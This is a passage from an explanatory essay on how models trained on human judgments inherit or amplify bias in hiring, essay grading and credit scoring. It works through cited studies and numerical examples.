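Cowgill tested the approach at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave around 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual, along with everyone who scored lower. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

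The informative cases are the roughly 30% of the 800 applicants whom the model approved but the recruiters would have rejected. Of these, 37% passed their interviews. According to Cowgill, they were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than applicants whom both the model and the recruiters approved, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those who joined were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted. Many had unconventional backgrounds, with degrees from less prestigious universities, no previous experience or no referral from an employee. Cowgill reports that women and racial minorities were among those who benefited.

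This is unusually direct evidence that a model trained on a company's own biased history can find good people whom its recruiters overlook. The evidence that noise in the recruiters' judgments was the reason is weaker. Cowgill says the gains were greatest for the kinds of applicants whom recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as his theory predicts. However, the section on noise in the 2020 draft has only a heading and no results. The experiment also posed little risk to applicants, because the model could only add interviews. Recruiters could still choose anyone it scored badly, which would not be true if the model made every decision.

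### Exploring on purpose

A company could learn more efficiently by interviewing some applicants partly because it knows little about people like them, instead of waiting for recruiters to make informative mistakes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared this strategy with ordinary machine learning, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

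Their ordinary model learned from past interviews which applicants the company would hire, then picked those with the highest predicted chance. The exploring model used the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose characteristics were rare in its training data. It therefore judged people by how good they might plausibly be. Both models updated their predictions as new results came in and picked as many people as the company's recruiters had.

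| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model tripled the hiring rate but chose fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. The exploring model chose more than twice as many as the recruiters, and its hiring rate was only slightly below the ordinary model's. Choosing better candidates therefore did not require interviewing fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Both models selected more women than the recruiters did.

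The ordinary model's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's theory, even though Li and colleagues deliberately trained the model only on interview outcomes, the label that can reverse bias. They rejected the other two labels because using them would confuse a recruiter's decision with its quality. But reversal also requires recruiters to act on useful information that is missing from the records, and there was little sign of this. The recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised forms as the model. Li and colleagues also found that strict recruiters picked no better candidates than lenient ones, although they should have picked better ones if they were spotting hidden talent. The interview outcomes may also be biased, because managers decided whom to hire.

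Li and colleagues used old records rather than a live trial, so they had to estimate how applicants who were never interviewed would have done, based on similar applicants who were. Their exploring model also learned only from those of its choices whom the company had interviewed. It therefore stayed uncertain for longer than a live version would, and may have kept favouring unfamiliar applicants for longer. In practice, the bonus for unfamiliar applicants shrinks as evidence accumulates, so an increase in diversity that came from the bonus alone would not last if the new candidates turned out to be weaker.

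A separate test used the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters instead of comparing similar applicants. Some borderline applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these, the ones the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

### How a slight lean becomes a rule

Without exploration to keep it from settling too early on its current estimates, a model that has to choose one answer can become far more biased than the people whose judgments it was trained on. The psychologists Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task that has a correct answer. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more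 happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets of faces, half of them sad. The network classified 65% of the sets as sad, a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with three points in the people's answers.

To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on three other sets of labels. The labels in the first set were all correct. In the second, they switched 3% of the correct labels, so that 53% were "sad". In the third, the labels were unrelated to the faces, but 53% were still "sad".

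| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Lean of the labels towards "sad" | Network's accuracy | Network's lean towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

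The last three sets of labels were equally biased towards "sad", but the more random the labels were, the more the network trained on them enlarged the bias. The network trained on random labels called every set of faces sad.

A network trained only to match the labels as often as possible should do this. When the faces carry no information about the label, always answering "sad" is right 53% of the time. Answering "sad" in a random 53% of cases preserves the original proportions but is right only 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). When the labels are accurate, the faces determine nearly every answer, so a small lean toward "sad" affects very few of them.

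People's answers fall between these extremes. Imagine 100 sets of faces, of which 40 look sad, 40 look happy and 20 are ambiguous. Suppose people call them sad 73%, 33% and 53% of the time respectively, or 53% overall. A model that picks the likelier answer will say "sad" for all 40 sad-looking sets and all 20 ambiguous ones, or 60% of the total. A model that reports the probabilities will give 73%, 33% and 53%, which still average 53%. The first model enlarges the bias because it converts probabilities into definite answers.

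*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) studies models that have accurate probabilities but always choose the most likely category. It proves that they enlarge bias most when the available information is useless, and not at all when they can predict perfectly. In between, the enlargement can't exceed the model's average error. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for models with two possible answers. When the two classes are hard to tell apart, even the best possible model may give one answer nearly every time because that answer was slightly more common.

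In the earlier example of judges who marked one group down by five points, a model that predicted their average score kept the bias at five points. The bias can grow when someone turns such predictions into acceptances and rejections. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines judges who wrongly reject some of the qualified members of one group. Suppose that 80% of this group's applicants with good CVs are qualified. If the judges wrongly reject 30% of those qualified applicants, 56% of the applicants with good CVs still have a positive label, and a model that picks the likelier label accepts every applicant with a good CV. If the share wrongly rejected rises only to 40%, 48% have a positive label, and the model rejects them all, including the qualified ones.

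A developer could avoid this by having the model choose at random in proportion to its probabilities. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that a model which has learned the probabilities well will then roughly keep the proportions of its training data, and that some models do so without being designed to. But random choice brings back the noise that the model was meant to remove, and few admissions offices would want to defend random decisions. The developer could instead move the cut-off to cancel the bias, but would need to know how large the bias is. Glickman and Sharot could measure it because they had chosen the faces and knew the correct answers. When the only data are people's judgments, as with reward models, nobody has the correct answers to compare them with.

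### People who learn from the model

An enlarged bias can also spread to the people who use the model. Glickman and Sharot asked 50 new participants to judge the faces, first alone and then with the network that had learned from people's answers. In the second part, participants answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched about a third of the time.

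Their first answers changed too, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for the same faces. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the network, the share averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They had picked up the network's bias, which was stronger than that of the people whose judgments it was trained on.

This did not happen when people learned only from one another. Participants who studied the original group's answers called 54.8% of the sets sad, about the same share as that group had. Another 50 people saw those answers as they worked, and their own judgments did not shift noticeably. People changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements with another person.

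To separate the effect of the answers from that of their supposed source, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that a person's answers came from an AI. Both groups became more biased over time, answering "sad" 55.3% and 54.6% of the time in the last block, but less so than participants who knew they were seeing the network's answers. The network's consistency and people's belief in the network both seem to have contributed to the bias. Cowgill's recruiters also deferred to the model, agreeing with 85% of its choices when they knew what it had recommended, compared with 60% when they did not.

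The influence can help when the model is accurate. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. Those who worked with an accurate program became more accurate, and those who worked with a biased one became more biased. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

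Biased advice may also be more persuasive when it agrees with what people already think. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 participants chose character traits for strangers based on a photograph. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed people's initial bias, but had less influence. This suggests that a model that corrects a common prejudice will influence people less than one that confirms it.

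If developers then use these people's judgments to train the next model, the bias could grow with each round. Glickman and Sharot's face experiment didn't test this, because it ended after people had learned from one network. According to the theory in *Data Feedback Loops*, more labels from people help keep repeated training stable, but this assumes that those people have not already picked up the model's bias.

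## Agreement with raters as a measure of quality: automated essay grading

Automated essay grading is the clearest commercial example of models imitating human judgment, because no later event shows whether an essay was good in the way that repayment shows whether a loan was sound. Examination boards therefore judge a grading program mainly by how closely it agrees with trained raters, and a program can pass that test while repeating the raters' prejudices.

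### How a scoring engine works

One of the best-documented engines is e-rater, owned by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes how it works. Developers give the engine thousands of essays that people have marked, and it measures 11 features of each. Nine concern the quality of the writing, such as grammatical errors, word length, the number of distinct parts in the essay and the average length of those parts. The other two concern vocabulary specific to the question. Developers then use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the raters' marks, much as Goldberg did with his psychologists' ratings.

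Newer engines use large language models. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) consider these models appealing because developers spend less effort designing features by hand. Some developers train the language model further on marked essays so that it learns to give the mark a rater would. Others give it only the scoring guide and the essay, which is called zero-shot scoring. A zero-shot grader has not been fitted to any board's raters, so its marks can differ more from theirs.

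### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is the share of essays on which the engine and a rater give exactly the same mark. Companies often advertise a looser statistic. According to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), CoGrader says its program came within one point of the official mark on 98.3% of 1,764 responses from Texas school tests. Such figures can be high for trivial reasons. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a language model on essays that raters had placed in a low, medium or high band. The model came within one band 99.98% of the time, but a program that called every essay "medium" would have done so 100% of the time.

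Researchers usually prefer *quadratic weighted kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − D / E

- **D** is the average squared difference between the engine's mark and the rater's mark for the same essay.
- **E** is the average squared difference one would expect if the same two sets of marks were paired at random.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than random pairing gives 0. Because the differences are squared, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

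Suppose raters mark 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. They give 10 essays a 2, 40 a 3, 40 a 4 and 10 a 5. Group A wrote 80 of the essays and group B wrote 20, with the same spread of marks in both groups. An engine agrees with the raters on every essay from group A but takes a point off half of group B's essays at each mark. Ten essays are therefore one point below the raters' mark, so D is 0.10. E is 1.40, and kappa is 1 − 0.10/1.40, or .93.

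This engine is excellent by the usual standards. It agrees exactly with the raters on 90% of essays and is within a point on the rest, but group B loses half a point on average. Kappa would still be about .93 if the same number of one-point errors fell at random on both groups, half upwards and half downwards.

Careful developers therefore also compare average marks group by group. They divide the gap between the engine's average and the raters' average by the standard deviation of the marks, which gives the *standardized mean difference*. For group B it would be about −0.6, a gap far too large to overlook.

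### Why a fairer engine can score worse

The group check works in that example because the raters were right. In a second example, the raters themselves wrongly take a point off half of group B's essays. One engine copies the raters perfectly, and another gives every essay the mark it deserves.

| Engine | Exact agreement with raters | Kappa | Result of the group check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the biased raters | 100% | 1.00 | No difference for group B |
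| Gives the deserved marks | 90% | .93 | Half a point too generous to group B |

Kappa doesn't depend on which set of marks is correct, so the fair engine gets the same .93 that the unfair engine got before. A board that chose an engine by its agreement with raters would pick the biased one, and the group check would support that choice.

This circularity is built into ordinary practice. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li of ETS measure an engine's quality by its kappa with human scores and its bias by the standardized mean difference. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) report that a language model trained on students' persuasive essays performed strongly on kappa, standardized mean difference and exact agreement. These measures are sensible ways to find errors that an engine adds, but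 using them means taking the human marks as correct.

Agreement with human graders establishes an essay-marking program's accuracy only if the graders are accurate, but public claims tend to omit this qualification. Perelman (2024) recounts how the University of Akron publicised a 2012 comparison of such programs with human graders, stating in its press release that the two had "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

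### What ETS found when it compared groups

A gap between groups in an engine's marks can come from the raters, from the engine's own features or from a real difference in the writing. The GRE offers unusually large samples for telling these apart. Chaitanya Ramineni, David Williamson and Vincent Weng compared e-rater with human raters on essays from 2009 and 2010, and Wendler and Bridgeman's collection includes these results for one of the test's two essay tasks:

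| Group | Essays | Average human mark | Average e-rater mark | E-rater minus human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |

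Most of the differences are tiny, and the researchers found no cause for concern by gender. An earlier comparison by Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali (2012) had similar results, with a somewhat larger gap for African Americans on the other task, where human raters gave them an average of 3.3 and e-rater gave them 3.1.

On average, human raters scored white writers 0.47 points higher than African American writers, and e-rater scored them 0.51 points higher, so the engine added 0.04 points to the gap. Comparing e-rater with those raters cannot show whether the other 0.47 points came from the quality of the essays or from the raters.

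Human marks in other collections raise the same problem. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a set of American school essays whose raters gave slightly higher marks to Asian and Pacific Islander students than to Black students, despite having had anti-bias training. It suggests that unequal schooling may explain some of this. If so, an engine that reproduces the gap is partly measuring a real difference in writing that has an unjust cause.

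The result for mainland China is different because the engine's scores diverged from the human raters' scores. Bridgeman and his colleagues found no such gap for Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, so they suspected coaching. Schools on the mainland encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. The essays from China were longer than average and scored well for organisation and vocabulary, although they contained more language errors. Five expert raters re-marked some of the essays for which e-rater's scores differed most from the human scores. Their review suggested that e-rater gave too much credit for length, penalised language errors too little and sometimes undervalued content.

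Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, attribute part of the mismatch to how the scores are determined. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might decide, for example, that an essay without an argument cannot get more than a 3, however polished it is, but in a weighted sum, enough polish can make up for the missing argument. In a passage quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, Ramineni and Williamson also write that raters learn to treat memorised text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it, whereas e-rater had no such training.

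This is good evidence that the engine's features created most of the gap, but it is not quite conclusive, because the experts who reviewed the disagreements were also human raters. Ramineni and Williamson left open whether the fault lay with e-rater, the humans or both.

### Language-model graders

Gayed's study of first languages shows how hard it can be to tell bias from a real difference. He trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays and ran it on 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Its kappa with the human raters was .702. But among essays that the raters had placed in the same band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 52% of the European group's low-rated essays into a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.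 It moved 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-rated essays into a lower band, but only 14% of the German speakers'.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may react to features of a writer's first language that have nothing to do with quality, or the European essays may be better within each broad band. His figures give some support to the second explanation. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers'. If one group writes better overall, its essays will probably also sit nearer the top of each band. Across the 11 languages, the model tended to give higher marks within a band to groups with a larger share of essays that humans rated high (a correlation of about .94). Hindi speakers, who are not in the European group, did well on both measures.

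The same pattern could arise if the model had learned to use signs of a writer's first language to predict the mark. That would improve its predictions on average, but it would be unfair to a Japanese speaker who writes unusually well. The original marks were finer and might show whether the model did this, but the public collection contains only the three bands.

Zero-shot graders can differ more from human raters. The Hechinger Report describes a draft study in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 13,121 school essays from 1 to 6 without showing it any scored examples. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than human raters did (3.2 compared with 4.3), and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. Johnson and Zhang did not know why.

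Asian American students may have lost more marks than others only because GPT-4o gave so few high marks. It gave three sixes, the top mark, where humans had given 732, and Asian American students had the highest average mark from humans. If GPT-4o had taken away a third of every essay's points above the minimum mark of 1, the overall average would have fallen from 3.7 to 2.8 and the Asian American average from 4.3 to 3.2, exactly as observed. Comparing Asian American students with other students given the same mark by humans would test this explanation.

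Experiments that hold the writing constant avoid this difficulty. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, reports that Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. The marks changed with cues about race, social class and schooling. Differences in the writing cannot explain this, and neither can prejudice copied from an examination board's raters, since the model had not been fitted to any board's marks.

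Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the writing style instead. He created 180 student responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing, with versions that contained grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two language models gave all three kinds of altered essay significantly lower marks, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, even when instructed not to. Marks in mathematics and programming hardly changed. The dataset is small and artificial, and a grammatical error can be a good reason to lower an essay's mark. Whether non-native phrasing should count is less clear, because it depends on what the test is meant to measure.

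Larger studies of this kind are scarce. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of research on marking second-language learners, found only nine studies that compared groups, and none that compared dialects. The typical group had 34 people. A simple comparison of two groups that small has a good chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly the size of e-rater's gap for mainland China. A study of this size could easily miss a bias that mattered to students and report no significant difference.

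### The developers' case

Supporters of automated marking point out that an engine does not tire, gives the same essay the same mark every time and never sees the student. Its owner can also check it continually against human marks. Wendler and Bridgeman add that no fundamental evidence shows that humans are better at assessing writing.

ETS has evidence that an automated scoring engine can do the work of a second rater. Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice, and used marks from one sitting to predict the final human mark from the other. One rater's marks predicted it to within half a point for 72.9% of people, two raters' marks for 76.6%, and one rater's marks combined with e-rater's for 77.7%. Removing noise would produce this kind of gain. But the study used human marks as the standard, so it could not detect a prejudice that the raters shared.

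The engine does less well when judged against measures from outside the test. Donald Powers and colleagues collected evidence of writing ability from about 1,700 prospective graduate students, including course essays and grades. An early version of e-rater predicted seven of the nine measures less well than a single human rater did. Its scores correlated at .24 with trained raters' marks for the course essays, for example, compared with .31 for one rater's scores. Goldberg's models used everything that his psychologists saw, but e-rater's features leave out an essay's argument, which a human rater reads. E-rater's consistency therefore has to make up for the missing information.

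Hiding the student's identity also helps less than it seems to. Neither GPT-4o nor the human raters in Johnson and Zhang's study knew the students' race, but an essay's phrasing alone can reveal a good deal about its writer.

The developers' strongest argument is continuous checking, at least for gaps that the engine itself creates. ETS found the mainland China problem this way and responded by keeping e-rater's marks out of GRE results. In the arrangement Wendler and Bridgeman describe, one person marks each essay and e-rater marks it as a check. If the two disagree, a second person reads the essay, and the final mark comes only from humans. This protects students from the engine's peculiarities, but not from prejudices that both readers share.

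### Essay scoring in Texas

Texas gives its engine more authority. Since December 2023, the Texas Education Agency has used it to mark written answers in its state school tests (STAAR). The engine marks each response first, and humans then mark at least a quarter of them. In spring 2026, more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests.

The agency calls this a hybrid model. In San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a spokesperson says that "human experts drive the scoring" and that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Officials also say the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one response to the next. That should keep its standards from drifting during marking, but it would not affect any bias the engine acquired during development. ESC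 Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a regional service centre for Texas schools, defends the engine by the usual standard, saying its reliability is comparable to that of human scorers checking one another.

Schools have come to trust the scores less. They asked for 2,758 reading responses to be re-marked in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Humans re-marked them and raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about a fifth of those submitted that year.

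That fifth is weaker evidence against the engine than it looks, because the agency does not allow a re-mark to lower a score (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*). If a second reader disagreed with the first mark 40% of the time, equally often in each direction, a fifth of the scores would rise even if the original marks were unbiased.

The corrections also don't show that the engine was worse than people. The engine had given 58% of the marks that were later raised and humans 42%, although humans had marked perhaps only a quarter of all responses. But humans may have received the harder cases, since the agency says it uses human judgment "where it matters most", and schools chose which responses to submit. A fairer test would have new raters re-mark a random sample of responses from both the engine and humans, without knowing the original marks, and would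 count the marks that should fall as well as those that should rise.

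## Outcomes seen only for the people who were chosen: credit scoring

Credit-scoring models may be less safe from prejudice than they seem. Unlike essay graders, they learn from records of whether borrowers repaid, but those records cover only people who got a loan, and for a long time loan officers decided who got one.

### From loan officers to scorecards

When the US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, people usually applied for loans in person at a bank. Individual loan officers decided whether to lend and at what price, and many people thought this discretion allowed them to discriminate (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025).

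A scorecard replaces that discretion with a points total. Each applicant gets points for recorded facts, such as years in the same job or no missed payments, and the lender approves anyone whose total is high enough. Statisticians set the points by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who did not.

Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, gives special status to scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). To qualify, developers must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from the recent past, design it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The regulation calls every other method, even a fully automated one, a "judgmental system".

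According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems under Reg B*, the definition matters legally only in determining whether a system may consider an applicant's age. Official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) confirms that the Act covers both scored and judgmental decisions. Still, the wording gave scoring an official claim to objectivity by contrasting sound statistics with judgment. None of the four conditions requires a system to be equally accurate for different groups. The condition about data refers to applicants, although a lender normally sees repayment only from those it accepted.

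### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Training a score only on accepted applicants creates what *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) calls sample bias, which can lead to the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. Developers can try to fill in the missing outcomes with *reject inference*, which assigns repayment outcomes to people who never got the loan. Depending on how developers assign them, past refusals can end up counted as evidence of risk.

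Suppose that 100 people from North Town and 100 from South Town apply for loans. Their recorded finances look alike, and 10 people from each town would default if they got a loan. The loan officers dislike South Town and refuse 50 of its applicants, but only 10 from North Town. Their choices have nothing to do with risk, so 9 of the 90 northern borrowers default, and 5 of the 50 southern ones. A developer then calculates each town's default rate:

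| How the developer treats refused applicants | North Town | South Town |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 10% | 10% |
| Assumes they would default twice as often as borrowers from the same town | 11% | 15% |
| Codes them all as defaulters | 19% | 55% |

In the last row, the officers' dislike of South Town is recorded as a default risk of 55%. A lender that refused anyone with a risk above 20% would reject the whole town. It would then get no new repayment records from there, and if the developer also coded the next 100 refusals as defaults, South Town's measured default rate would be 100%.

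Coding every refusal as a default is the crudest approach, but the middle row has the same problem on a smaller scale. The middle row's assumption would be reasonable if the officers had refused people for good reasons. The lender cannot tell from its data whether they did, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews more careful methods. Augmentation gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants. James Heckman's two-stage model estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's default together, to allow for unrecorded facts that affected both. Some lenders, though not all, can also buy records of how refused applicants handled other debts.

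Kozodoi's method has the model label some refused applicants itself, then retrains it with those labels included. He found that this worked better than earlier techniques on real credit data. But *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve scores. It sees more promise in correcting how lenders evaluate a score, since a test on accepted applicants leaves out refused applicants, just as the training data does. A lender could observe outcomes instead of guessing them by lending to a few people it would normally refuse, much as Li and colleagues' exploring model sought out unfamiliar job applicants, but it would have to bear the losses.

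### Thin credit files

Past lending also affects how informative a score is about each person. Someone who has had several loans over many years has a detailed credit history, while someone who has had few or none has what lenders call a *thin file*.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, on the credit records of 50 million Americans, linked to data on their mortgages and social background. To include people who had been refused a mortgage, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. It was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and about 9% lower for people on low incomes than for those on higher ones.

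A lender may refuse people loans because their credit scores are inaccurate, even if the scores aren't biased against them. Suppose two groups each contain 50 safe borrowers, who have a 5% chance of default, and 50 risky borrowers, who have a 35% chance. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk is below 15%. Group A has full credit files, so the score identifies every safe borrower and the lender accepts all 50. Group B has thin files, and the score classifies only 60% of applicants correctly. The 50 people it marks as safe are 30 safe borrowers and 20 risky ones. Their average risk is 17%, so the lender refuses everyone in group B.

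The score is not slanted against group B, because 17% is the correct average risk for the people it marks as safe. Removing prejudice from past decisions would not change that figure. Adding points for everyone in the group would get risky borrowers approved along with safe ones, so the lender needs information that tells them apart. Noise does not always reduce approvals. If the lender accepted risks of up to 25%, it would approve all of group B but only half of group A.

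Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores does reduce the number of mortgages minority applicants get in the United States. Banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine how well they serve their communities, and the extra loans show how well borrowers near the cut-off repay. Blattner and Nelson used this pattern to build a model of lenders' decisions. In the model, making scores equally precise for everyone shrank the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who were good risks.

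Better algorithms barely narrowed the difference in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group, changing how much each group counted in training, and applying machine learning to hundreds of facts from credit files. About half of the difference came from what the files contained, including how many loans and years they covered. The remedy is therefore better data, perhaps including records of rent payments.

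Thin credit files may result from past prejudice. Blattner and Nelson suggest the term "credit score hysteresis" for a cycle in which people who cannot get credit today have less credit history when they next apply. Even an unprejudiced score can therefore pass on the effects of earlier, prejudiced refusals.

### Loan officers and algorithms compared

In the early 1990s, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants about eight percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) makes a similar comparison with confidential data from 2018 and 2019, after automated underwriting became widespread. Government-backed mortgage programs use software that recommends whether to approve an application. The software does not use race or neighbourhood,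 but lenders can add stricter rules of their own.

Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for the software's recommendation, credit scores, debts and other recorded risks, the gap with white applicants was two percentage points for Black applicants and about one point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Even these gaps may overstate unequal treatment, because they were close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at strict ones. That pattern would be expected if minority applicants were somewhat riskier in ways the data omitted, such as having lower savings.

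This is good evidence that lenders now treat applicants with the same recorded risk much more alike than they used to, but weaker evidence that automation is the reason. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the change to better compliance with fair-lending law, and they found no clear sign that gaps were smaller at online lenders, whose customers never meet a loan officer. Because they take credit scores as given, they also cannot detect the unequal accuracy that Blattner and Nelson found, a problem they acknowledge but do not study.

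Automation seems to have done less to equalise prices. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, examined government-backed mortgages, where differences in borrowers' risk should matter little to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky borrowers, costing them more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders had similar gaps to other lenders on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Bhutta and Hizmo have argued that apparent price gaps on the insured loans may arise because some groups more often pay an upfront fee for a lower rate.

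Bartlett and colleagues' 2019 working paper was more favourable to algorithms on approvals, reporting that online lenders did not discriminate at all. Bhutta and colleagues object that Bartlett's estimates of denial gaps do not account for credit scores. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* uses other data and also reports mixed results, with automated underwriting associated with smaller gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost.

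More sophisticated prediction may not change much. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Andreas Fuster and others as evidence that it could slightly reduce gaps in refusals. Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 version of that study to warn that machine learning can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

Unlike most of these researchers, Coots and colleagues could see everything the lender's algorithm used. They studied 79,251 personal loans that an online platform had approved and priced in 2019 without human involvement, and compared the profits on loans to different racial and gender groups. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and gender largely from their names. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn about the same, so a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk.

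Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. So the platform was undercharging Black borrowers and men for their risk and overcharging women. The platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, so this pricing was not deliberate policy.

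The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same information, without race or gender. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Including race and gender corrected both errors, so leaving out gender had made the score less impartial toward women. Fair-lending law does not allow lenders to use either characteristic.

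### Language models as underwriters

A general-purpose language model that assesses a loan application relies on patterns in human-written text and on later training meant to make its answers acceptable. It has not been fitted to a lender's repayment records, so its recommendation resembles a loan officer's judgment more than a credit score.

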